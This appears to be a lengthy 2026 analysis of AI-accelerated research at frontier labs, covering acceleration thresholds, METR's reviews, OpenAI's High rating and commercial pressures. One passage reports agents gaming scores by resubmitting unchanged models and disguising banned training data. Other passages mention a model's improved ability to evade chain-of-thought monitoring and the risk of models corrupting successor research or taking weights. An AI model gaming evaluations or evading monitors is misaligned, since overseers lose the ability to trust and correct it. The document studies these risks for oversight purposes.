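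The leading method for each of the ten faults also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents overtook the best human idea for each fault after 6.4 hours on average. The model cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

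This wasn't a fair comparison, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the best of many noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is.

A separate comparison is more relevant to who directs research. The group started 30 new runs from a human idea and let the AI choose the direction in another 30, and the two sets did about equally well. Human guidance about what to try may therefore add little when results can be scored well. People still chose the faults, the benchmarks and the rules, but this is a much smaller role than directing each project.

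Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model train a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received only part of its alignment training. Trained on about 2,400 examples, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The result is impressive, but Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the final score. The stronger model was also only two points ahead on Epoch's index, so we can learn little from the result about supervising a far more capable model.

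Monitors flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. In others, it had tried to disguise banned training data. The monitors found no cheating behind the methods that the group reported, but they ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so they might share some of its blind spots.

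The study doesn't show that AI can find faults nobody has described, or fix faults that appear only during days of independent work. The researchers also didn't check whether the improvements last after extensive further reinforcement learning. They warn that safety may progress more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. OpenAI has likewise said it can't assume safety will keep pace.

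Failures on harder safety problems might be less visible. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated safety research could fail even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage it. Much of alignment research consists of vague tasks whose results are hard to judge, so people and agents may overlook the same systematic errors. A lab could then be wrongly confident that its next model was safe. Researchers could test for this by giving agents old alignment questions whose plausible answers later turned out to be wrong, and checking how often the agents and their human reviewers notice the mistake.

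## Thresholds and the evidence that should trigger action

The largest labs have written policies on what they will do if AI speeds up their research too much. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework each describe a level of capability or research speed, and the safeguards the lab should have ready by the time it reaches that level. Writing this down in advance helps because a lab that has just trained a valuable model has a strong incentive to judge it safe enough.

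### What the thresholds say

Anthropic's threshold is "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". In Cotra's paraphrase of the version that took effect in July 2026, the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects its overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the speedup comes from AI automating research, rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs. The August risk report, quoted by SiliconANGLE, describes the threshold more briefly as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates".

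This threshold is easier to cross than it may sound, because Anthropic only has to expect a doubling and have a plausible case that AI is responsible. It could therefore cross the threshold before any finished model shows a doubling. But "overall" progress presumably includes messy work that benchmarks miss, so a doubling on gradable tasks alone might not count.

80,000 Hours explains that by the time Anthropic crosses the threshold, it plans to have security that could stop the world's best-resourced hackers, including governments, and to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development. Security matters because anyone who stole the model could use it to speed up their own research without any safeguards. Monitoring might catch a model that interferes with work on its successor, but neither measure requires Anthropic to slow down.

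The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's framework sets two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers about as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer would, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. Signs of that would be an agent that outperforms human research scientists, or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, a pace sustained for several months.

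Google DeepMind's 2025 framework had two capability levels. A model reaches the first when its use makes AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, and the second when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost.

Labs with these policies could react to the same speed-up at very different times. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling the pace with fixed experiment compute requires a 3.5-fold uplift, while quintupling it requires about a 19-fold uplift. A lab could therefore be well past Anthropic's threshold but far below OpenAI's Critical level. It could also reach OpenAI's High level with little change in pace if its researchers were mostly waiting for chips rather than engineers.

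### From February to August

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. METR reviewed the argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, but found that the report didn't adequately support it. With only the report's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated an important field.

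METR had several complaints about Anthropic's staff survey, including that the company counted a missing answer as a no. Its more important objection was that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before it could do all of it. A lab that watches only for full automation could miss a doubling in the speed of research. Under the July definition, such a doubling counts even if people still do much of the work.

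Anthropic planned to revise the report, so METR wrote a second review that accounted for the expected changes. That review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still found the conclusion inadequately supported. By May the question was also a little out of date, since Mythos Preview had overtaken Opus 4.6 in April.

Anthropic published its next report in August. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less confidence, because its models had become too capable for its best task-based tests. It therefore had to rely more on estimates of its own pace, which had risen "by less than a factor of 2", according to the public report.

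METR later calculated 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version. The public statement would be equally true of 1.97 or 1.1, and readers could not tell which was closer. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than the error in any of these estimates.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's "early warning threshold". These judgments are consistent, because an early warning has to come while the risk is still low if the lab is to have time to act on it. A lab whose pace is 1.97 times the old one and rising should also expect to reach 2 soon, and under the July definition that expectation is enough to cross the threshold.

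### The November filings

In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, which could be below or above the threshold. Anthropic went further on 2 November, saying that it "may imminently meet" its threshold in an updated version of the prospectus it had to publish before selling shares. According to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026), the company based this statement on internal estimates and its expectations for future models, not current ones.

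According to the same filing, Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In the third quarter, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic had earlier reported an eightfold rise for the second quarter, but it used a different baseline, so output didn't necessarily grow more than fivefold in one quarter.

Code counts like these would make a poor threshold. In Kwa's simplest model, a 45-fold rise implies an uplift of 6.7 if coding took half of researchers' time before AI, or 3.6 if it took a third. Greenblatt's formula converts these uplifts to 2.8 and 2.0 times the old pace. The same count could therefore put Anthropic well past its threshold or almost exactly on it, even if all the new code was useful.

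Anthropic amended its prospectus again on 10 November. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, citing Gizmodo, reports that Anthropic treats the threshold as already met in the new version. 80,000 Hours reads the filing the same way, and says the company based its view on its current pace and its next models. METR had published its findings five days earlier, which may well have influenced the change, though Anthropic could already have been planning it.

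Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications, according to 80,000 Hours. Under its policy, the safeguards should be ready by the time the company crosses the threshold, so this is a weak response unless most of them already exist. The planned measures include broader monitoring of the models, stronger infrastructure and more intensive testing for weaknesses, according to Playtech. Anthropic's report on its pace, which Sam McCandlish had promised within weeks, is also meant to cover where the company stands against its policy and what new steps it is taking, according to the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces.

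Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the day before the filing, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

### Several numbers for one threshold

Part of the disagreement over when Anthropic crossed its threshold is about the baseline. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August that AI hadn't yet doubled the speed of the company's research. That statement compares Anthropic with a hypothetical lab that has today's staff and chips but no AI, while the definition Cotra describes compares Anthropic with its own past.

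METR's figures lead to different results under the two comparisons. They imply that Anthropic is moving at about twice its old pace with AI and would move at 1.2 times its old pace without it, so AI makes it only 1.7 times as fast (2/1.2). Under the August comparison, Anthropic would have to reach 2.4 times its old pace to cross the threshold.

The speed-up also depends on the baseline. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, when staff already had some help from AI, so a baseline from before AI mattered could give a larger speed-up. But the definition uses the fastest sustained rate from that earlier period. If Anthropic improved faster then than it did in METR's baseline, the speed-up would be smaller.

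| What one measures | Speed-up | Against a line at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark progress since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 | Just below |
| The same, if AI had already made the earlier period 10% faster | 2.1 | Just above |
| The same, after allowing for a one-off jump at Mythos, as Toby Ord suggests | 1.4 | Well below |
| METR's overall judgement of progress on well-specified tasks | About 2 | On the line |
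| Anthropic's current pace, compared with its pace today without AI | 1.7 | Below |

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment, judged from the public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That seems to follow from the most natural reading of the July definition, mainly because the company only has to expect a doubling. Someone who insisted on an observed doubling of overall progress could still reasonably say that nobody has shown one.

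### OpenAI's High rating

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 and rated it High for self-improvement. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach that level. OpenAI's system card describes five tests, which thezvi quotes.

| Test | Stage | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Initial | Work out why an OpenAI experiment failed, from its code and logs |
| KernelGen 1P | Initial | Write a small program that does a calculation on an OpenAI chip faster than a reference version, with the same output |
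| NanoGPT | Secondary | Reduce the time it takes to train a small language model to a set accuracy |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Secondary | Improve an already trained model at a given task, with limited time and computing |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Secondary | Train a model on competition data and make predictions about examples it hasn't seen |

Thezvi calls the NanoGPT result a huge jump. He also wishes that OpenAI were more curious about why some scores had fallen.

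All five tests have a clear goal, and none requires the model to choose a research question. Debugging a failed experiment probably comes closest to the judgement people still supply. The tests are therefore much better at detecting a capable engineering assistant than at detecting full automation. Thezvi considers them good enough when combined with the experience of staff who use the model. That seems right, but it makes the rating depend partly on OpenAI's opinion of its own model.

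A general capability score wouldn't have settled the matter either. Astra and Sol have very close scores on OpenAI's version of the Epoch index, although only Astra reached High. Either the specialised tests detect something the index misses, or the High threshold happened to fall between two similar models.

OpenAI expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour, strengthened the containment of internal training and testing, and tightened its internal security. The company worries that a model could corrupt research on its successors and that research agents could get hold of passwords or model weights. Thezvi doubts that the safeguards would be enough when they mattered most, and the model's improved ability to evade chain-of-thought monitoring supports this doubt.

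OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra its first *externally released* model to reach the High threshold, so an internal model may have reached it earlier. A lab that rates models only at release might not finish rating a model until it has already done months of research.

### How much proof to require

METR estimates the benchmark speed-up at 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If we treat that interval as a rough probability distribution, there is about a 40% chance that the true speed-up is at least 2. Anthropic sets its threshold at 2 but doesn't seem to specify how sure it must be of having crossed it.

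Two labs can both set their threshold at a doubling but act at very different central estimates, depending on how much confidence they require. Suppose the uncertainty always has the same proportions as in METR's estimate. A lab that waits until the whole interval is above 2 won't act until its central estimate reaches about 2.5 (2 × 1.9/1.5). A lab that acts as soon as it can't rule out a doubling will do so at about 1.4 (2 × 1.9/2.8).

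A sensible standard depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *W* be the cost of acting when the lab hasn't crossed the line, and *L* the cost of failing to act when it has. If *p* is the probability that it has crossed, acting is better when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, or:

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *L*)

Suppose failing to introduce better monitoring in time would do nine times as much harm as introducing it too early. The lab should then introduce it once the probability of an accelerating feedback loop reaches 10%. For a long pause in training, the two harms might be equal, and the lab would wait until the probability reached 50%. At 40%, it should improve its monitoring but not yet pause training.

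It therefore makes little sense to tie every safeguard to one threshold. Labs could introduce cheap measures, such as keeping complete records of what agents do, well before they expect a doubling, and save expensive ones for stronger evidence. Security against governments is expensive, but work on it also has to start early because it takes a long time to build. Rachel Steratore, a senior researcher at RAND, also says that now is the time to prepare, according to Marketplace. RAND has published a report on recursive self-improvement and automated AI research.

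### Evidence that arrives late

Anthropic warned in its 2 November filing that the data it uses to judge its pace arrive with a delay, so it may not recognise a major acceleration until after it has happened. METR's verdict on the July models came 113 days after the date it referred to. By then, Anthropic had finished training at least two newer models. If the pace had doubled, those 113 days would have brought as much progress as more than seven months did before.

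Some of this delay is hard to avoid, because it takes several models to establish a trend. If Anthropic's old pace of about 13.6 points a year doubled, its best score would be only 3.4 points above the old trend after three months. That is about the error that Epoch AI reports for a single leading model.

METR recommended in its May review that Anthropic report other evidence that is more of a leading indicator. One option is to measure uplift whenever staff get a new model. METR's pilot comparing Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 took each participant only eight hours, so a lab could run something similar in the first week, before the new model had helped build a successor. If the results suggested that researchers' total uplift was approaching 3.5, the lab would have reason to expect a doubling even if its benchmark scores hadn't changed yet.

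These early signs are less certain than a finished trend. A new model might, for example, help greatly with one kind of task and hardly at all with the rest. Under the July definition, Anthropic can still act on expectations without waiting for better data. But two honest people can expect quite different things from the same evidence, and someone has to decide which expectation to act on.

### Who decides that a lab has crossed the line

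Anthropic itself writes the policy, collects the data and decides which evidence outsiders may publish. McCandlish, who defended the redactions in METR's report, is a co-founder and the company's responsible scaling officer, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR openly disagreed about July, but Anthropic had no obligation to accept its view.

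The company can also change the definition of a threshold. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, its thresholds used to be simpler statements and are now more specific and detailed. More detail can make a definition harder to dispute. But if the company rewrites the definition as evidence comes in, outsiders will struggle to tell whether it has become safer or just moved the threshold.

Anthropic and OpenAI have at least shown that they will report uncomfortable conclusions about themselves. Anthropic described the threshold as imminent before METR published, and thezvi gives OpenAI credit for admitting that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High. Self-assessment has some value, but it works best when outsiders can see the same evidence and disagree in public.

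One improvement would be to have an outside evaluator decide whether a lab has crossed the threshold, and let the lab respond under its published policy. Another would be to reverse the burden of proof, so that the safeguards apply unless the lab can show that it is below the threshold. With an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, Anthropic couldn't have shown this in October. A lab that has to act only on clear proof can benefit from uncertainty about its pace, so reversing the burden would also encourage labs to measure their pace more precisely.

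Anthropic's threshold also covers only speed. If people lost track of the research while the pace stayed at 1.5 times the old one, the definition wouldn't require the company to respond. In the filing that Infobae describes, Anthropic says it doesn't expect to be able to safely let Claude build successive generations of models by itself, without meaningful human oversight or understanding. The company is considering a policy change to keep people in charge. Such a rule would need a measurable quantity to be useful, such as the share of planted faults that reviewers catch.

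### Observations that would favour each reading

The most useful observations would differ between controlled leverage and runaway progress. A high share of AI-written code doesn't help distinguish them, because we would expect it in either case. The first six rows of the table mostly measure speed and the last four mostly measure control, and a lab could do well on one group and badly on the other.

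| What to watch | Would favour controlled leverage | Would favour runaway progress | Where it stood in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace across generations of models | It settles at a new constant rate or falls back | It rises with each generation | Anthropic's estimates rose from at least 1.5 to 1.7, and METR's was 1.9, but the methods differed |
| Research gained from each index point | It stays well below about 15% | It stays above about 15% as models improve | Averages of 1.5% to 9%, probably rising |
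| Bottlenecks | Experiments wait longer for chips, and each gain costs more | Labs keep finding ways around every shortage | METR saw no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months, but wasn't confident |
| Open-ended research | Agents still need frequent correction on messy projects | Agents do as well there as on gradable tasks | Human judges clearly rejected both agent-written papers in the summer trial |
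| Other labs | Anthropic levels off after catching up | OpenAI's models speed up a second time | One clear change of pace at each company so far |
| How AI contributes | Mostly as an assistant to researchers | Mostly through research it does by itself | Mostly as an assistant, with some signs of a larger autonomous role soon |
| Choice of research goals | People propose and compare the main options | Agents supply the options and people approve them | High-level planning was a minimal part of OpenAI's agents' output in August |
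| Human understanding | Reviewers catch planted faults and can explain changes | Approvals continue but reviewers miss the faults | Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published figures |
| Ability to stop | A pause reduces the total amount of research | Other models take over the paused model's work | OpenAI paused training twice, but restricting Astra in August cut total computing in the work it analysed by only about 2% |
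| Time for testing | Tests finish before a model works on its successor | Research starts before the tests finish | OpenAI requires a safety review before staff use a model, but the dates that would show the order aren't public |

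## How commercial pressure affects the pace and the evidence

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, nine days after the filing in which it treated its acceleration threshold as met. Commercial pressure can make a lab work faster, discourage it from slowing down, and bias what it tells outsiders. Each effect can occur without the others. For example, a lab might be honest with outsiders but unable to pause for financial reasons, or it might exaggerate without speeding up.

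### The loop from revenue to chips

A lab sells access to its models, spends the money on chips, and trains better models, which bring in more money. Todd calls this a flywheel. It would work even if people did all the research, so it is different from the loop in which AI improves AI.

Anthropic's prospectus contains the best public figures on this loop. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* gives revenue up to June 2026, and Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO* gives third-quarter revenue. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) mentions quarterly revenue of $11.5 billion, which must be for the second quarter of 2026. Subtracting that from the revenue up to June gives the first quarter's revenue.

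| Period | Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million |
| 2024 | $386 million |
| 2025 | $4.58 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | About $4.8 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.5 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | About $17 billion |

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier, but growth slowed during 2026. Revenue rose 2.4-fold from the first quarter to the second and 1.5-fold from the second to the third. In the spring, Todd had doubted that Anthropic could sustain its growth, because there weren't enough chips to serve its customers. Chip rental prices, which normally fall by about 30% a year, had just risen by 30% in four months.

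Anthropic has committed to spend more than $70 billion on computing over the next 12 months, more than $450 billion by 2030 and another $450 billion by 2045, according to Business Today. At the third-quarter rate, its annual revenue would be about $68 billion, less than the first year's computing commitment. Business Today also reports a net loss of $80 billion for the first half of 2026 and attributes it largely to computing. Computing can hardly explain all of it, since the six-month loss exceeds the roughly $70 billion committed for the next 12 months. An accounting charge probably explains much of the loss.

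Investors cover the gap. Anthropic received about $91.6 billion from its public offering and $26.0 billion from a separate sale of shares to seven technology companies, before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Together, these sums are more than one and a half times the first year's computing bill.

A lab that sells shares can buy more chips without first selling a better model, as it would have to if it relied on revenue. It spends money that investors expect it to earn back later. The feedback loop therefore depends partly on investors' beliefs about future models, which affect how fast the lab can train them.

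Some of the money also returns to the companies that invested it. The seven companies include chipmakers and cloud providers, and Nvidia planned to buy $10 billion of the shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. PitchBook (2026) notes that Amazon and Google are both Anthropic's largest investors and its largest sources of revenue. If Anthropic spends Nvidia's investment on Nvidia's chips, the deal is weak evidence that customers find AI worth its price, though the chips still train better models. Anthropic could also lose revenue and funding together if one of these partners lost interest.

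The earlier feedback calculation, which was based on lab revenue tripling each year, put the strength of the revenue loop at about 0.4. At a strength of 1, the loop would sustain itself. Anthropic's revenue grew 12-fold while its models gained perhaps 26 points on its own index (1.9 times the old rate of 13.6 a year). That is about 10% more revenue for each point, which gives a strength of roughly 0.6. The true figure is lower, partly because some of the new customers would otherwise have paid OpenAI. Their spending helps Anthropic buy chips but doesn't add to the industry's total revenue.

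The revenue loop is slower than the research loop and easier to interrupt because customers, investors and builders all have to cooperate, while researchers can adopt a better training method without them. But the loops reinforce each other. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from coding, the skill that also helps its researchers most, so the company would have a strong commercial reason to improve its models' coding even if nobody there wanted to automate research.

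### When slowing down alone makes sense

Suppose two labs compete for a market worth 100. If both race or both slow down, they share it equally. If only one slows down, it gets 20 and the other gets 80. A catastrophe would destroy the market, and its probability is 10% if both slow down, 25% if one races, and 30% if both race. A lab's expected result is its share of the market multiplied by the chance of avoiding the catastrophe. The last column is for a lab that also cares about the harm to everyone else, which it counts as a loss of 200 if the catastrophe happens. The numbers are invented to show what the choice depends on.

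| This lab | Its rival | Result if the lab counts only its business | Result if it also counts a catastrophe as a loss of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows down | Slows down | 45 | 25 |
| Races | Slows down | 60 | 10 |
| Slows down | Races | 15 | −35 |
| Races | Races | 35 | −25 |

A lab that considers only its commercial payoff does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both labs therefore race and each get a payoff of 35, although each would have got 45 if both had slowed down. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

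A lab that also counts the wider harm prefers to slow down if its rival does (25 against 10), but still races if its rival races (−25 against −35). If it slowed down while its rival raced, it would lose 20 in expected business and reduce the chance of catastrophe by only 5 percentage points. Slowing down would then be worthwhile only if the lab put the wider harm at more than 400, since 5% of 400 is 20.

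According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said in June that it would slow down or pause only if other labs at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, because a halt by one company would just change who leads. It had already dropped its pledge to pause regardless of competitors when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Under the revised policy, it need not pause if it lacks a significant lead.

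The exception for a lead makes sense in the example. Suppose a leading lab would take 60% of the market if both labs raced and 50% if it slowed alone. Slowing would cost it only 4.5 in expected business, so it would be worthwhile if the lab valued the wider harm at more than 90, instead of more than 400. But Anthropic judges its own lead, and a company that doesn't want to pause can nearly always find a rival close behind. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and xAI but described its lead as potentially fleeting, partly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion.

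Labs also depend on each other more than the example suggests. Inter Capital describes a contract under which Anthropic pays SpaceX, which owns the rival lab xAI, $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029. Either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice. SpaceX earns money from Anthropic's growth but could withdraw a large supply of chips fairly quickly. Google owns part of Anthropic, so it loses less when customers choose Anthropic over Google.

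### The pacing proposals

Better verification can change a lab's choice without changing what anyone values. In the example, a lab that counts the wider harm should slow down if it thinks its rival is at least 40% likely to do the same. At 30% it should race, even though it would much prefer that both slowed down.

Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, proposed embedding outside evaluators in the labs, then coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and then cooperating globally. Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for others. Amodei named METR as a suitable evaluator, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said he also supported independent evaluators with access like an employee's, according to ETV Bharat. An evaluator inside each lab could confirm that the lab had paused as promised. But this would reassure a rival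 only if the evaluator could report it freely, and Anthropic had the right to redact METR's account of the company's pace.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI all supported the call for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express. Their support is weaker evidence of restraint than it sounds, because in both columns of the table a lab does better if both labs slow down than if both race. Even a lab that cares only about its business can therefore sincerely endorse a slowdown for everyone. A lab would give stronger evidence if it agreed to let someone else check whether it had slowed down, or accepted a penalty if it hadn't.

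*Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that slowing down might give "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. Returning to the 2025 pace might not gain that much time. If those capabilities are a year away at double that pace, returning to it would gain one year. If they are six months away, it would gain only six months, and labs would have to go slower than they did in 2025 to gain more.

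Jensen Huang, who then led Nvidia, and President Trump both rejected the call for a slowdown. The Associated Press reported in late September that Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI, and he had said a few days earlier that the United States would not slow down. A slowdown would make demand for Nvidia's chips less urgent, which is a reason to examine Huang's view carefully but not to dismiss it.

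One serious argument against slowing down is that racing may barely affect the chance of catastrophe. If that chance were 10% whatever the labs did, slowing would only delay benefits that could be large. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Amodei spoke at the share listing of losing his father to a disease that later became curable. Another argument is that countries face the same choice as companies, and a slowdown limited to American labs would leave foreign ones free to catch up.

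ETV Bharat notes that the Trump administration has encouraged the companies to police themselves. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Because nobody can enforce the accord in court, it does little to change the companies' incentives. Auditors could still make promises about pace easier to believe if the companies let them examine how fast development is moving.

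### Restraint after the share sale

At the listing, Amodei promised to pace both training and deployment, and said that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure". With over $100 billion in new funding, the company can survive a delay that might have bankrupted it before. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns, so they are allowed to slow down but not required to.

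However, the computing commitments make lost revenue more dangerous. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic must pay most of them whether or not it uses the capacity. During a pause in training, Anthropic could use the chips to serve customers, and revenue might even rise for a while. But it would lose revenue later, when a rival sold a better model, and would still owe the computing payments. A long product delay would therefore test Amodei's promise more severely than a few weeks without training.

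The founders also have a lot of money at stake. Each of the seven planned to sell roughly $260 million of shares and keep shares worth more than $18 billion, according to Business Today. A 10% fall in the share price would cost each of them more than $1.8 billion. They may well put safety first anyway, but they can now see how much money they could lose by slowing down.

OpenAI was due to go public later in 2026, and Altman has said it postponed the listing to deal with safety concerns. This may be an example of a lab giving up money for safety. But AI shares had also been falling, so the delay may have cost OpenAI less than it appears.

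### Does the lab exaggerate or understate?

A company selling shares gains from sounding close to self-improvement, because investors pay for future growth. But METR, an outside group with access to Anthropic's data, gave a higher estimate of Anthropic's pace than the company did, and judged that its public risk report had understated the acceleration. If Anthropic had exaggerated its pace to attract investors, METR's estimate should have been lower.

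The evidence on productivity fits the suspicion better. Anthropic's staff have reported gains well above outside estimates, and its figures on AI-written code came out days after it filed to go public. But Anthropic called its eightfold rise in code "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" when it published the figure. It also played down an internal survey of 18 researchers that Todd describes. One thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers further.

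Anthropic publishes impressive numbers and then qualifies them, which is different from lying. But this may still mislead an ordinary investor about as much as a lie would, because journalists are more likely to repeat "eight times as much code" than the caveat.

In its IPO prospectus, Anthropic cites an estimate that AI's cumulative global economic impact will reach $22.5 trillion through 2031 and calls it probably too low, according to Mint. The estimate serves as a sales pitch, since nobody can check it before buying the shares. In the same filing, the company warns of risks from AI systems acting on their own, as Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026) reports, and of catastrophic or existential risks to society.

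Those warnings don't settle the matter, because the company can benefit from them. They protect it if investors later sue, and they imply that its models are extremely powerful. The November warnings about acceleration evidently didn't deter many investors. Orders reached nearly seven times the number of shares available, and Anthropic priced the offering at $83 a share, above its range of $70 to $78, for a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Investors had many other reasons to want the shares, so this demand doesn't show that the warnings helped.

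The opposite suspicion is that a lab will stay just below a threshold that would cost it money to cross. The August risk report looks like an example, since only the private version included the possibility that the speed-up might exceed a factor of 2. Brinsa reports METR's view that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's later actions count against deliberate concealment. It gave METR the private version, let METR publish the discrepancy, and announced in November that it might be about to meet the threshold. A company determined to avoid the cost of new safeguards would be unlikely to do all this. But Anthropic's circumstances had also changed. Its models had improved, METR was about to publish, and an omission from a prospectus is legally riskier than an optimistic phrase in a risk report. The most likely explanation for August seems to be ordinary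 bias, in which a company unsure whether it has crossed a threshold chooses the more convenient wording.

Both suspicions can be partly right. A lab can impress customers with the amount of code its models write while reassuring safety researchers that overall progress has less than doubled. Both statements can be true because code output and overall progress are different quantities.

### The redactions

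Sam McCandlish said details were redacted from METR's report because they were commercially sensitive, as well as out of worry that they might help other labs go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

A lab could justify removing the same passages either to protect its business or to avoid speeding up the AI race. If Anthropic has found a better way to organise its research agents, a rival that learned of it would take Anthropic's customers and also speed up the race. Nobody can therefore infer the motive from the omission alone.

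How Anthropic handled information that wouldn't help rivals is a better test of its motives. It left in METR's conclusions that it had understated its acceleration and had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold, which it would likely have removed if it mainly wanted to protect its reputation. But the redactions also limited how METR could present more detailed estimates of the acceleration, according to ETV Bharat. That restriction is harder to justify on safety grounds, because a more exact figure would do very little to help a rival match Anthropic's speed.

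Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic also made no redactions to their review, although it could have redacted any part of it or vetoed it entirely, and that they changed none of their conclusions. The review was based only on Anthropic's internal risk report, however, so it probably contained fewer technical secrets. The three METR reviewers expect different terms for future work, following Anthropic's announcement on independent evaluators.

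Because of the redactions, the public must rely on METR's judgement "more than we consider ideal", as METR itself put it. Salvaggio notes METR's close ties to the industry and describes the report as commissioned. METR takes no payment, but it uses the labs' models for free in its own research and engineering, and it could lose that access if a lab stopped cooperating. So far it has still been willing to criticise Anthropic.

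A second evaluator could reduce this dependence. Anthropic could give another group the full report and underlying data, and let it say whether it reached the same conclusions, without publishing the methods. Anthropic could also release redacted passages after about a year, when rivals would gain less from them. That would be too late to inform decisions about the current models, but it would show people whether the redactions had been reasonable, and the company would know this when deciding what to redact.

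### What Google told the public and its investors

*2027*, by The Random Archivist, describes two statements by Google's leaders in October 2026. On 14 October, while discussing Gemini 4 Argon, co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill". He said Google's researchers and models were creating the next models together. On 28 October, chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors on an earnings call that AI was already helping Google train and release models faster. He expected recursive self-improvement to bring further acceleration over the next 12 months.

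Brin was describing weak recursion, since people still worked alongside the models. As The Random Archivist reports them, neither statement included a measurement of how much faster Google was moving. Google's published task data seem less impressive, at least by Naam's reading. Pichai may still be right, but investors had little evidence to check his claim against.

The statements make it less likely that acceleration is limited to Anthropic, but they would be stronger evidence if Google had nothing to gain from them. A company spending heavily on chips has to persuade shareholders that the spending will pay off, and faster progress is an obvious argument that it will.

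Google DeepMind backed a slowdown in September, and Pichai promised investors acceleration in October. The payoff table shows how both can be sincere. Google might prefer that everyone slow down and still plan to go faster because it doesn't expect its competitors to slow down.

### How much to discount a claim

A claim is good evidence if the speaker would have been much less likely to make it if it were false. In odds, where a 30% probability is 0.3/0.7:

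odds after the claim = odds before × (chance of the claim if true / chance of the claim if false)

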